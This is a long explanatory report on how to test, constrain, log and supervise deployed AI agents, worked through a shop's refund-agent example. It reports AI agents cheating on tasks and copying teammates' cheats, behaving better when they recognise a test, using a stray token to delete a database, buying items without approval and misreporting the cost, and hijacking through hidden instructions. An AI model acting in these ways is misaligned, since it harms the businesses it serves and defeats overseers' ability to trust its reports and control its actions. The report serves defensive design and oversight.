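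By this rule, showing that an agent fails in fewer than 1 in 100 runs takes about 300 runs without a failure, and showing that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. Showing that it makes fewer than one destructive deletion in 10 million runs would take about 30 million runs without one.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. The shop would then need about 4,700 runs in total, with no second failure, to support the claim of 1 in 1,000. If the shop changes the agent to fix the fault, it is testing a new agent and has to restart the count. Ignoring failures once they are fixed would eventually make almost any agent look safe.

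The acceptable failure rate depends on how much a failure costs. Suppose the shop is willing to lose an average of €0.10 per complaint to wrong refunds. If a limit in the refund tool's code keeps every mistake to €100 or less, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is low enough, which takes about 3,000 clean runs to support. If a mistake could cost €4,000, the rate must be below 1 in 40,000, which takes about 120,000 clean runs. The limit needs only a few tests, because ordinary code treats every €4,000 refund the same way. For a small company, adding the limit is much cheaper than running another 117,000 tests.

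The rule also shows how little the published studies can establish about rare disasters. In the Princeton study, each model attempted 26 airline tasks five times, for a total of 130 runs. Even a perfect record would only put the failure rate below about 2.3%. That bound would be too low, because repeating a task shows whether an agent is consistent but very little about how it handles a new task. Counting each task once gives a bound of about 12%.

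Other industries can't confirm very low failure rates by testing alone either. US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but confirming that would take three billion accident-free test hours, which nobody can fly before approving an aircraft. Aviation rules therefore also specify how engineers must develop the software and the conditions in which it has to work. For AI agents, the equivalents are limits on what the agent can do and ways to undo its actions.

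### Why a clean record can mislead

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the runs are independent, the test tasks resemble the real ones, the tester notices every failure and the agent doesn't change afterwards. Testers of AI agents can rarely be sure of all four.

Agents' failures are not independent when the agents can see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A shop that tests its refund agent alone has not tested how it will behave in a team of agents with shared notes, where one failure could quickly become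 hundreds.

The test tasks also have to resemble the real ones, in the right proportions. A shop might test its agent on last spring's complaints and switch it on in December, when more orders are gifts and the person complaining is often not the one who paid. The 3,000 clean runs would be sound evidence about spring complaints but weaker evidence about December's. Old complaints that staff resolved also tend to be complete, because someone has already asked for the missing details. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study in which models given incomplete requests tended to invent plausible values instead of asking. The shop should therefore include customers' first messages as they stood before staff replied, and complaints that the agent ought to refuse or pass to a person.

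If the check misses half of all failures, 3,000 apparently clean runs only show a failure rate below 1 in 500, not 1 in 1,000. Missed failures are common enough that AISI, which used a language model to search its records for cheating, treats its rates as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards institute, had people confirm each case of cheating its search tool flagged, but this could not find the cases the tool had missed. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known opportunities to cheat in the test tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. This makes the count of those cheats much more dependable, though the planted opportunities may differ from the ones an agent would find in real work.

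Agents change, often without any decision by the adopter. The model developer may release a new version, the agent developer may rewrite the instructions, or the shop may connect another tool. An update can improve average performance while making the agent worse in one respect. Rabanser and colleagues found that some of the latest models were worse than earlier ones at telling their successes from their failures on GAIA. The instructions and software around a model also matter. In OpenAI's test after the Hugging Face break-in, the same model could behave far better with those of the ChatGPT product. Test results for a model alone, or for last month's version of a product, are therefore weak evidence about the current product.

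The shop can keep its test complaints and run them again after each change. It should hold some of them back while it adjusts the agent's instructions. Otherwise the instructions may work for those complaints and little else.

More testing doesn't help if the model can recognise a test and behaves better in one, because even ten thousand clean runs may only show how the agent acts when it's being tested. Testers can reveal the test by accident, as the Princeton team did when its file paths contained the benchmark's name, GAIA. A shop can use realistic names, amounts and messages, but it can't be certain that the model won't recognise the test. It can rely less on the test by limiting the agent to small refunds and few customers at first, and having staff check a random sample of live refunds.

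### Who should do the testing

Rabanser and colleagues want reliability to count in deployment decisions, as certification does in aviation. They recommend testing agents repeatedly and under varied conditions instead of relying on a single score, and they want developers to design agents for reliability as well as capability. They also recommend minimum scores before an agent leaves its pilot phase and stricter requirements for agents that work with less supervision. They don't assign each task to a company, but the costs and the available information suggest how to divide the tasks.

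Model developers and agent developers should publish a reliability profile for each release. It should include results from tests with repeated runs, reworded requests and broken tools, and the number and severity of rule violations. Developers can run these tests once for thousands of customers. An agent developer is the only party that can test the finished product before anyone buys it. It should also give buyers a test mode in which the refund tool behaves normally but moves no money, because a shop without one has to test the agent on its own customers.

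Developers can make published profiles look better by choosing flattering tests or training their models to do well on them. Rabanser and colleagues warn that their own metrics could be gamed in this way, and that companies could use a good score to justify releasing an agent too early. They regard reliability testing as necessary but not sufficient.

The adopter has to test the whole job, including everything that depends on its own policy, products and customers. Albayaydh and colleagues found that agents that can do each part of a task often fail when they have to combine the parts, so testing the order lookup and the refund tool separately would not be enough.

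The threshold should rise with the agent's autonomy. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable without supervision. If the refund agent only drafts replies for staff to send, the shop might accept a few errors in 200 test complaints, but this is safe only if staff actually read the drafts. Before letting the agent pay refunds of up to €100 unattended, the shop might require 3,000 runs without a wrong payment. It could leave larger refunds to staff, however well the agent performs.

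Checking 3,000 test results at two minutes each would take a small shop's staff 100 hours. A short program can reduce that work by comparing the amount, delivery date and order number with the shop's records, leaving only the ambiguous cases for people to read. The agent developer could also pool anonymised test complaints from many shops. If 3,000 tests are still too many, the shop should run fewer, accept the weaker claim they support, and lower its refund limit to match. With 300 clean runs and a €10 limit, the bound on its average loss is €0.10 per complaint, the same as with 3,000 clean runs and a €100 limit.

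### Outside evaluators and common standards

Adopters can't check a model developer's claims without access to its tests, and developers have a commercial interest in good results. Outside evaluators can help with both problems, but few are fully independent of the companies they examine. Gray Swan, for example, pays for its public tests itself, keeps the tasks secret so that they stay out of training data, and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. But it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it helps that it publishes the data for each model, which lets others look for signs of favouritism.

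METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how much an evaluation can depend on what the company agrees to share. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and first planned for the researchers to spend two days at its offices. It then invited them back twice. Before the last visit, METR had noted that its records were incomplete, and OpenAI provided a fuller set. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000. The extra access made the final report considerably stronger, and OpenAI deserves credit for granting it. But an evaluator that relies on invitations can't promise adopters an equally thorough investigation next time, when the findings may be more embarrassing to the company.

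Outside evaluations of models can't replace the other tests either. METR and AISI look mainly for dangerous behaviour in the most advanced models, and neither will check whether a lamp shop's agent applies its returns policy correctly. An evaluator hired by the agent developer could run that kind of check for a product with many customers, provided that it tests the version those customers use and can publish unfavourable results.

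Common standards would make these results easier to compare, but the field hasn't agreed on basic definitions. Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues say they can't apply this definition directly to AI agents because there is no agreed mix of tasks, the surrounding software and data keep changing, and people disagree about whether reaching the right result by an unsafe route counts as a failure. They present their metrics as a working substitute and call for shared definitions, test sets and reference software.

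The disagreement already affects published figures. AISI counts an agent as cheating if it leaves the permitted scope of a test or does something the rules explicitly forbid. One of NIST's categories covers agents that solve a task with information they weren't supposed to have, whether or not a rule forbade it. Gray Swan also includes agents that reach a goal in a way that undermines it, as in the case of the deleted file. An adopter can compare two models on Gray Swan's list, but a 4% cheating rate there and a 4% rate from AISI may describe quite different behaviour. Any law that requires companies to test their agents will have the same problem unless it specifies what they must count.

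## Which safeguards fall to the developer and which to the adopter?

Testing cannot show that a refund agent will never make a disastrous payment, so somebody also has to limit what the agent can do and be able to stop it. In May 2026, AI researchers, companies and officials met in Singapore to discuss who should do this and other questions. The meeting led to the Singapore Consensus, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents sets out ten principles and divides the work on each among model developers, agent developers, adopters and cloud platforms.

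| Principle | Agent developer's main task | Adopter's main task |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limit access to the current task | Decide which actions need fresh permission |
| Traceable identity | Give each agent its own credentials | Manage and renew them |
| Auditability | Build the logs | Set them up and protect them |
| Validated deployment | Build realistic tests | Decide what an agent must pass before it goes live |
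| Adversarial resilience | Attack the agent in tests | Test its connections to the adopter's own systems |
| Multi-agent stability | Set rules for how agents share work | Test the agents together |
| Runtime assurance | Protect the agent's memory and allow restoration | Decide what should trigger an intervention |
| Interruptibility | Build stop controls the agent cannot alter | Decide when to use them |
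| Legibility | Make the agent's plans understandable | Choose which decisions to flag to users |
| Human oversight | Build ways for people to review actions | Choose which actions need review |

Cloud platforms have their own tasks under four of the report's principles, mostly providing secure environments for agents to run in. Model developers have their own tasks under only two. They should attack their models in tests before release, and they should supply verifiable information about each model and announce important changes. Their list is short partly because the report mostly leaves out risks that agents inherit from their models. It therefore covers few of the faults that a model developer could fix once for everyone, such as a tendency to use stray passwords. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed to the report.

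The contributors call their findings exploratory. They looked for practices that several companies or governments had independently adopted or recommended, and they relied heavily on companies' own documents. Such agreement is good evidence that a practice is feasible, but it doesn't show how many failures it prevents.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access that its current task needs. Administrators of ordinary software often set permissions once, but an agent's task can change from one minute to the next, so its permissions should change too. When the customer with the broken lamp writes in, the program around the model could issue a temporary credential for that customer's order only. The model then produces a refund request. Before passing it on, the program checks that the order matches the credential, that the amount exceeds neither €100 nor the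 price paid, and that the order has no earlier refund. The credential expires when the conversation ends.

Refunds need a daily cap as well as a cap on each one. The shop whose agent made 300 ineligible refunds in a weekend could have lost up to €30,000 with only a €100 cap on each refund. Adding a cap of €500 a day would have limited the loss to at most €1,000, although some customers would have had to wait for staff on busy days.

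The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cybersecurity agencies in five countries, describes a hypothetical case like this one. An organisation lets an agent sort support tickets and look up accounts. The organisation connects another company's scheduling tool without reviewing the tool's access, and the system checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who takes over the scheduling tool can use those old permissions to change accounts, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend checking permissions again for every request and separating agents that do different jobs.

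The agent developer has to build the temporary credentials and the checks, and the payment service can add its own cap. The shop has to choose the amounts, because it knows its prices and how much it can afford to lose. If the developer leaves the daily cap blank for the shop to fill in, and the shop assumes the product comes with a sensible one, there is no cap. The developer can prevent this by making the refund tool block every payment until the shop has entered a limit.

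### Isolated execution

Least privilege limits the actions an agent may request from other systems. Isolation limits which files and systems it can reach at all by running it in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that blocks access to files outside it and to any network address not on an approved list. The refund agent's list would contain the order database, the payment service and the shop's messaging system.

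Anthropic's engineers argue that a sandbox needs to restrict both file access and network access, because a hijacked agent can use a gap in one restriction to get around the other. A sandbox that either hid the file containing the token or blocked requests to Railway would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS.

Sandboxes can fail, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face break-in. Even a perfect sandbox won't stop the agent from sending a wrong refund to the payment service over an approved connection, so the shop still needs the refund caps.

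A cloud platform can provide the sandbox, but the agent developer has to design a product that works inside it. A developer that also hosts the product should enforce the isolation itself. If the shop runs the agent on rented servers, the shop and the cloud platform are responsible for isolation, and the shop must not give the agent administrator access to the whole machine. A shop that moves from a hosted product to its own server may not realise that it has taken on this responsibility.

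Misunderstandings between the developer and the cloud platform can also cause failures. Suppose the developer stores the list of completed refunds inside the sandbox, and the platform routinely replaces sandboxes. The list disappears, and the agent refunds the lamp again. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) examines failures like this, in which an agent runs correctly until an ordinary restart, replacement or shutdown removes something it depends on. The developer should store the list somewhere that survives a restart. The payment service can also reject a second request with the same reference number.

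### Checks while the agent runs

An agent that passed its tests may behave differently months later, even if nobody has changed the model. For example, if a customer tells a shop's agent that the shop always waives the 30-day limit on returning gifts, and the agent saves this as a fact, it could then refund every late gift return.

The developer can reduce this risk by having the program compare new information with the shop's policy before storing it. The developer can also save dated copies of the agent's memory, so that the shop can restore the version from before the false rule was stored.

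A separate monitor can catch errors that get past these checks. It might compare the number and size of refunds with the usual pattern, and pause payments if the share of complaints that end in a refund jumps from 40% to 90%. It should take its figures from the payment service, not from the agent.

The Singapore report says the developer, the cloud platform or an independent operator could supply this monitoring. That flexibility is reasonable, but each company can easily assume that another is watching. The shop should get the name of the responsible company in writing. It also has to set the alert thresholds itself, because it knows that returns always rise in January. A monitor is useless if nobody turns it on, as OpenAI found with the one that reads its models' reasoning.

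### Stopping the agent and undoing its work

A stop button that only sends the model a message is unreliable, because the model may not follow it. A dependable stop button acts on the systems around the model. When the shop's manager presses it, the payment service cancels the agent's credential, so any new refund request from the agent fails. The program then ends the agent's runs and passes open complaints to staff. The agent must have no access to the button and no way to obtain a new credential.

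Staff may hesitate to shut down an agent while hundreds of customers are waiting. The Singapore report describes IBM's proposal to respond in stages, first slowing the agent's tool calls, then cutting off sensitive tools, and shutting the agent down completely only in critical cases. The refund agent could lose its refund tool but continue to answer questions about deliveries.

Stopping the agent or restoring an earlier version of it, which is one common meaning of "rollback", doesn't recover money it has already paid out. To make refunds reversible, the payment service or the agent developer could hold each one for 24 hours before sending the money. A shop that discovers the problem on Sunday morning could then cancel most of Saturday's wrong refunds.

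Google Cloud suggests grouping related actions so that people can reverse them together. For a refund, the group would include the payment, the order status and the stock record. Nobody can recall a confirmation email, so the agent should send it only after the hold ends. The hold makes honest customers wait an extra day for their money. The shop could reduce this inconvenience by holding only refunds above €30, but smaller ones would then be hard to recover.

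The agent developer has to build the stop control, and the shop has to decide who may use it and when. Under the Singapore report, whoever controls the environment in which the agent acts is responsible for reversing its effects. That may be the adopter, the platform or both. The shop may also believe that the developer's undo button cancels payments when it only restores the agent's settings. The shop can check this before launch by issuing a few test refunds and trying to undo them.

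### Choosing the work and starting small

The cybersecurity agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether they could simplify a task or drop it. A strict reading of this advice would probably rule out an agent that pays refunds. But the risk of a task depends partly on the safeguards around it. An agent that can pay out at most €500 a day, after a 24-hour hold, is a much smaller risk to the shop than one with open access to the shop's account.

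*Position* (2026), a paper on using language models in business, recommends starting with frequent, repeatable tasks that have explicit criteria for success. Refunds for broken lamps fit that description, but deciding whether a loyal customer deserves a goodwill payment does not, because two experienced employees might reasonably disagree.

Companies have mostly kept deployed agents under tight control. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people responsible for 86 agents in regular use or pilots, and interviewed 20 teams. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Sixteen of the 20 teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. Some teams gave their agents read-only access or a restricted interface to live systems, and some started with their own employees as users because mistakes there do less harm.

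These results show what was practical in 2025, when Pan and colleagues collected their data. Companies may allow longer runs now that models are better. The study also doesn't compare successful agents with abandoned ones, so it can't show that tight control caused their success.

*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) found similar caution in software development at 12 companies. People or automated checks reviewed the results when agents had regular duties. Four companies had tried more advanced uses but had not made them part of everyday work.

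A staged rollout lets an adopter extend an agent's powers as evidence accumulates. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a research survey, describes one sequence: a replay of old cases, sandbox tests, a small live trial, an independent review and then a wider release. The shop could replay last year's complaints, then have the agent draft replies for staff, and then let it pay refunds of up to €10 to one customer in 20. After a review, the shop could raise both the refund limit and the share of customers.

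The shop should also decide in advance which failures would send the agent back a stage, such as two wrong payments in a week. Otherwise the people who have spent months on the project will have to judge, after each failure, whether it was serious enough to justify that.

### Updates, owners and plans for failure

A model update can undo much of this preparation. Pan and colleagues describe a team that kept an old model running alongside newer ones because an upgrade can break an agent's workflow. The engineers who built *AURA* (2026), a system of agents that finds problems in recommendation software, compare its results with past results before upgrading a model. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* lists other things to track, including instructions, tools, permissions and approval rules.

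The shop can recheck its agent before an update only if it knows one is coming. The model developer therefore has to announce the change and keep the old version available for a while, and the agent developer has to pass the notice on. At one company that Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues studied, staff needed old model versions to reproduce earlier results, so continued access became a contractual concern. A small shop has little power to negotiate such terms, but an agent developer with thousands of customers has much more.

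The agent also needs an owner. At AURA, a named person is responsible for every change that goes live, which gives engineers a strong reason to check what the agents suggest. The refund agent's owner should receive all the alerts and be able to stop the agent without asking anyone. A deputy should have the same power so that weekends are covered.

The owner should write down how to find affected customers, who will contact them and how staff will process refunds while the agent is off. The cybersecurity agencies recommend testing such plans. A practice run could show that nobody left at the shop knows how to issue a refund by hand, so stopping the agent would stop all refunds.

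### The limits of shared responsibility

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *Agentic AI* (2025) argues that developers and adopters must share responsibility because they control and see different things. The argument is sound, but the think tank receives funding from businesses, and companies that sell agents, including Salesforce and Workday, supported the paper. One duty the paper gives adopters, making sure that an agent is "implemented and used responsibly", is so broad that a developer could use it to blame the adopter for almost any failure.

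*AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) warns that the division of responsibility also affects whether companies use agents at all. It predicts cautious and uneven adoption if adopters carry all of the responsibility. If platforms carry it, they may restrict agents severely. If nobody knows who carries it, companies may put off using agents, and people who are harmed may get no compensation. These predictions are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure any of the effects.

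A more precise rule would have the agent developer build each safeguard and deliver it switched on, while the adopter sets the limits and must explicitly choose to turn anything off. Developers could reasonably object that strict settings make a product tedious and that many customers will disable them on the first day. Some will, but they will have knowingly decided to go without a safeguard, rather than lacking it because nobody filled in a setting.

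### Open-source agents

This rule is hard to apply when no company sells the agent. Anyone can download OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became very popular in early 2026, and run it on their own computer. The Singapore report cites a warning from Huawei Cloud that OpenClaw can run with all of its user's permissions, so an attacker who takes it over gains control of the whole machine. A shop that installs OpenClaw and connects it to a payment account takes on the jobs of both agent developer and adopter.

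*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) illustrates how much work checking an agent can involve. Its author built a system on OpenClaw, investigated 22 incidents and published 827 checks, with help from Claude. A refund agent might need far fewer, but most shops couldn't write or maintain even a small fraction of that number.

Other parties can still protect these users. OpenClaw's maintainers choose its default settings. A cloud platform that offers OpenClaw as a ready-made service can run it in a sandbox, and a payment service can cap how much any outside program may pay out. Volunteers who give software away may reasonably refuse to take responsibility for every use of it, so the cloud platform's and payment service's safeguards become more important.

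### Small adopters

Small companies also struggle with the expert work that official guidance calls for, even when they buy a commercial product. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners wrote their guidance mainly for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry. Their prerequisites include analysing likely attacks, using credentials that expire after each job and regularly testing an incident response team. They also want organisations to use only components that they fully understand, which a shop with five employees cannot do. Most large companies can't do this for language models either.

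The agent developer could do most of this work once for all its customers by supplying the sandbox, the expiring credentials and the monitor. The shop would then fill in a short set-up page with the largest refund per order and per day, the length of the hold and the phone number for alerts. It would still need to test the stop control and have someone who can issue refunds by hand. If a product has no daily limit or no way to cut off the refund tool, a small shop should use it only to draft replies and have staff issue the refunds.

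## What must be recorded so that a failure can be traced?

The shop usually needs a trace, the ordered record of one agent run, to find out why an agent went wrong. Refund caps and stop buttons limit the damage but don't reveal the cause, and until the shop knows the cause, it can't tell which safeguard to fix. The principle of auditability requires that authorised people can reconstruct and check what an agent did. They must also be able to tell which agent acted, for whom and with whose permission, which is called traceable identity.

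### A wrong refund, step by step

An engineer can often reproduce a fault in ordinary software by running the same code on the same input. An agent may act differently the second time, so the trace has to preserve the first run in detail. It also has to preserve the original request. Clicking a button clearly records what a user wanted, but an agent has to work that out from emails, photos or voice messages, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards.

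Suppose the agent refunds €4,000 for a €40 lamp. The shop's order database stores prices in cents, but the refund tool expects euros.

| Time | Entry in the trace |
|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Run starts: agent version 3.2, exact model version, instructions version 14 |
| 10:02:11 | Authority: act for the shop on order 1182 only; refund up to €100 alone, more with staff approval |
| 10:02:11 | Refund tool's description: "Pays money back for an order", with a field called "amount" and no unit |
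| 10:02:12 | Customer's message: the lamp arrived broken |
| 10:02:15 | Tool call: look up order 1182. Result: lamp, 4000 cents, delivered nine days ago |
| 10:02:19 | Tool call: refund order 1182, amount 4000. Result: on hold, because €4,000 needs approval |
| 10:02:20 | Request shown to Marta, an employee: "Refund €4,000 for order 1182 (lamp, €40)?" |
| 10:02:22 | Marta approves |
| 10:02:23 | Payment service sends €4,000 and returns a reference number |

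The tool's description gave no unit, so the model sent the price in cents because it had received the price in cents. The agent developer wrote that description and should correct it. Marta then took two seconds to approve a refund of a hundred times the price, with both figures on her screen. That was careless, although the shop shares the blame if it sends her hundreds of requests a day.

A slightly different trace would point to a different cause. If the description had specified euros, the same tool call would be a model error. If the agent had been authorised to refund €5,000 alone, the payment would have gone out without Marta seeing it, and the main fault would be a wrong permission. The trace should therefore include who set each limit and when. If the screen had shown only "Approve refund for order 1182?", Marta could not have noticed the mistake, and the developer's screen design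 would be at fault. The trace should therefore record what the approver saw as well as the approval.

### Why the agent's explanation isn't enough

The trace shows what the model did but only suggests why. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the developer may be able to log it. If the reasoning here read "the price is 4000, so the refund is 4000", investigators would know where to look. But written reasoning, like the PocketOS agent's "confession", may not match what led to the action.

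An agent's report of its own actions can be wrong too. *Before AI Agents Act, We Need Answers* (Joshi, 2025) describes a user who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find the nearby shop with the cheapest eggs. The agent reportedly bought a dozen for $31 without approval and then misreported the cost. The shop's receipt is much better evidence of the price than the agent's report.

The developer can test an explanation by rerunning the case in the product's test mode, for example 20 times with the original tool description and 20 times with "in euros" added. If the agent sends 4000 in 17 of the first 20 runs and in none of the others, the missing unit very probably caused the error, regardless of the explanation in the model's reasoning. The developer can only do this if the trace contains the exact texts and the old model is still available.

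### Acting for someone without logging in as them

A company can connect an agent to a payment service by giving it the login of an employee, Marta. This is quick, but the payment service will then record every refund as Marta's, including those she knew nothing about. South instead recommends delegation, in which Marta logs in and allows the agent to issue certain refunds. The login system then gives the agent a token that names both Marta, who granted the authority, and the agent using it. The payment service checks the token and records both names.

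The technology for this simple case largely exists. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind many "log in with Google" buttons, so that users can delegate authority to agents. But many companies haven't given their agents identities. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys. If five agents share a key, the key shows the payment service that one of them sent the €4,000, but not which one.

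People outside the company, such as a customer whose order the agent cancelled by mistake, also need a way to find whoever is responsible. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare linking an agent to a person or company with car licence plates, which link a car to a driver through a registry. They stress that this doesn't require publishing the name. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only to authorised parties, such as for legal action.

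Delegation becomes much harder when agents pass work to one another. The shop's agent might ask a warehouse's agent to confirm a return, and that agent might ask a courier's. Each should receive less authority than the one before, so the courier's agent might be able to see a parcel number but not issue refunds. Otsuka and colleagues write that existing standards handle a single delegation well, but they found no deployed system that can prove which person authorised an action three or four steps down the chain.

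Withdrawing authority is also difficult. South warns that if a user cancels the first agent's access, the cancellation may not immediately reach agents further down the chain. Restricting each token to a few actions would at least limit the damage. For now, a shop can avoid most of the problem by never letting its agent pass on the power to issue refunds.

In early 2026, the US standards institute asked companies how to tie an agent's actions to a person's authorisation, and how to log those actions so that nobody can tamper with the record (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). Its proposed project would start with agents inside organisations and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later.

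Even perfect identification wouldn't show that an agent is behaving properly. If a customer hijacked a refund agent by hiding instructions in a receipt, the agent's token would still be valid, and the payment service would correctly record which agent paid and for whom. Investigators would need the receipt's text to discover the attack.

### How to detect changes to a log

Whoever controls the log controls much of the evidence in a dispute. If the agent developer hosts the product, the developer holds the trace that could prove its tool description was faulty, and so has a reason to tamper with it. The shop has a reason too, because the same trace shows that its employee approved the refund in two seconds.

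A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length. Changing a single character produces a completely different code, and finding a second text with the same code is practically impossible. Each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ*₋₁, *rᵢ*)

Here *rᵢ* is record number *i*, *hᵢ* is its hash and *H* is the hash function. Suppose somebody at the shop changes the time of Marta's approval from 10:02:22 to 10:03:22 to make her look more careful. That record no longer matches its hash. If the person replaces that hash too, the next record's hash no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

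Someone with full control of the log could alter a record and hide the change by recalculating every later hash. To make such changes detectable, the agent developer could send the day's last hash to the shop and the payment service every night. With SHA-256, a common hash function, this is a string of 64 characters that contains no readable customer data. If anyone later alters a record from before that night, the chain will no longer match the copies held by the shop and the payment service. A record altered on the day it was made, before that day's hash is sent, could still escape detection.

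A hash chain also can't show that a record was true or complete when it was created. Otsuka and colleagues note that records are only as trustworthy as the systems that produce them. A developer could omit the faulty tool description from the start, and the chain would still pass every check.

Independent records help show whether a trace is complete. The payment service has its own entry for the €4,000, so comparing the two records would reveal if the trace left that payment out. The shop should also receive its own copy of each trace as the agent works, instead of requesting one after a dispute begins.

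### Common formats

Investigators can combine records from different products more easily if those products use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets formats for recording what software does, has been developing such names for AI agents. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers whole agent runs, including the agent's identifier and version, the data source, the model that the program requested and the model that replied. Comparing the two models can reveal that a company has switched models without telling its customers.

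OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a separate format for recording individual tool calls. It recommends recording the tool's name but makes the parameters and results optional. By default, products that follow the conventions also leave out the agent's instructions, the user's messages and the model's output. OpenTelemetry advises against recording full tool definitions by default because they can be large.

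With these defaults, the trace of the lamp refund would show that the agent looked up an order and then used the refund tool. It wouldn't contain the price in cents, the amount of 4000 or the definition of the amount field, so nobody could tell from it whether the fault was a bad tool description or a model error. In the April 2026 version, the format for tool calls also had no field for who approved a call or under what authority. A developer that wants a useful trace has to switch on the optional fields and add some of its own.

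The conventions are also changing. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, every release from 1.37 to 1.41 changed the AI fields, and one renamed the field for the model's provider. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the OpenTelemetry project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had published no official release there by 21 August. Developers should still use the conventions rather than invent their own formats, and each trace should include the version it follows.

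### Privacy and cost

OpenTelemetry's cautious defaults are sensible because customers' messages can contain addresses, health details or photos of their homes, and keeping all of them increases storage costs and the harm from a data breach. For agents in regular use, OpenTelemetry recommends storing sensitive or bulky content separately and putting only a reference in the trace. An engineer without access to a customer's complaint could then still see that a refund call failed.

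The shop could delete messages and photos after six months but keep amounts, versions and approvals for longer. A hash chain can allow these deletions if it contains only a hash of each message. The developer should mix a random value into each message's hash and delete that value along with the message. Otherwise somebody could guess a short message and use the hash to confirm the guess. Passwords and access tokens should never go into a trace, because an agent that can read old traces could find and use them, as Cursor's agent did with the token at PocketOS.

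Under this compromise, the shop could still show after six months that the agent refunded too much, but it might not be able to show what the customer had asked for. Otsuka and colleagues describe a deeper conflict. Investigators need to link events across agents and over time, but strong privacy protection depends on keeping those events unlinked. They found no framework that provides both this linking and strong privacy protection.

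Storage cost is a weak reason not to keep a refund agent's traces. If each trace takes up 50 kilobytes, 100,000 of them need only 5 gigabytes. Coding agents that run for days produce far more text, and examining it can be a bigger problem than storing it, as METR found at OpenAI.

### Who builds, protects and reads the records

The agent developer should build the logging, because only it can record what happens inside the product. From the start, it should turn on the optional fields needed to diagnose a wrong refund and store sensitive content separately. It should also let the shop export its traces in a common format. Shavit and colleagues also suggested giving users a ledger of the agent's actions, which would let the customer with the lamp spot a wrong refund without reading a technical log.

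The adopter has to decide who may read the traces and how long to keep them, within any legal requirements such as the EU's record-keeping rules for high-risk AI. It also has to protect them. The agent must not be able to edit or delete its own traces, so its credentials should only let it add new records.

When several agents work together, whoever runs the orchestration, the software that passes tasks between them, should keep their records coherent. A shop that connects products from three companies is running the orchestration itself, even if it doesn't realise this. Each job can have one identifier that every agent includes in its records, and each record can refer to the one that triggered it. The agents' clocks also have to agree, or an approval could appear to come after the payment it authorised. In the survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 24.4% of organisations had full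 visibility into communication between their agents.

Buying a monitoring product doesn't remove the need for this work. Wang's company, TrueFoundry, sells a gateway that records requests between agents, models and tools. Wang acknowledges that such a gateway can't record calls that bypass it or work inside the agent's own software. An employee who connects an unapproved agent to the shop's systems may leave no trace. Otsuka and colleagues warn that strict identity rules can encourage this, because staff whose agents don't qualify may use those agents elsewhere.

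Records help prevent failures only if someone reads them, and adopters can easily overestimate how closely they are watching their agents. In the same survey, organisations reported 82% confidence in their ability to govern agents, but on average they actively monitored or secured only 47.1% of them. Someone must also act on any warning in the records, which did not happen at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in.

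A small shop can automate most of the review with a short program that compares every refund with the price paid and flags approvals that took less than three seconds. The agent's owner could then read the flagged traces, any linked to customer complaints, and a random 20 each week. The program would have flagged the lamp refund within minutes, early enough to cancel the payment if the shop holds refunds for 24 hours.

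## Can people reliably supervise agents?

Marta took two seconds to approve a €4,000 refund for a €40 lamp, although both figures were on her screen. Many companies rely on human oversight to catch errors that their other safeguards miss, and the EU's AI Act will require it for high-risk systems. Human oversight means any arrangement in which people monitor, approve, stop or reverse an agent's actions. It works only if people notice the agent's errors, and participants in recent experiments missed most of them.

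### Four ways to supervise an agent

| Mode | In the refund example | What it demands of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Marta approves every refund before the money moves | Judging each request afresh, although nearly all of them are fine |
| Monitoring with power to intervene | Marta watches the agent work and can stop it | Staying alert while nothing happens, then acting fast |
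| Reviewing in batches | Marta checks the day's refunds together | Understanding decisions that she didn't make |
| Supervising with another AI | A second model checks every refund and sends Marta the doubtful ones | Judging the hard cases, and knowing what the second model tends to miss |

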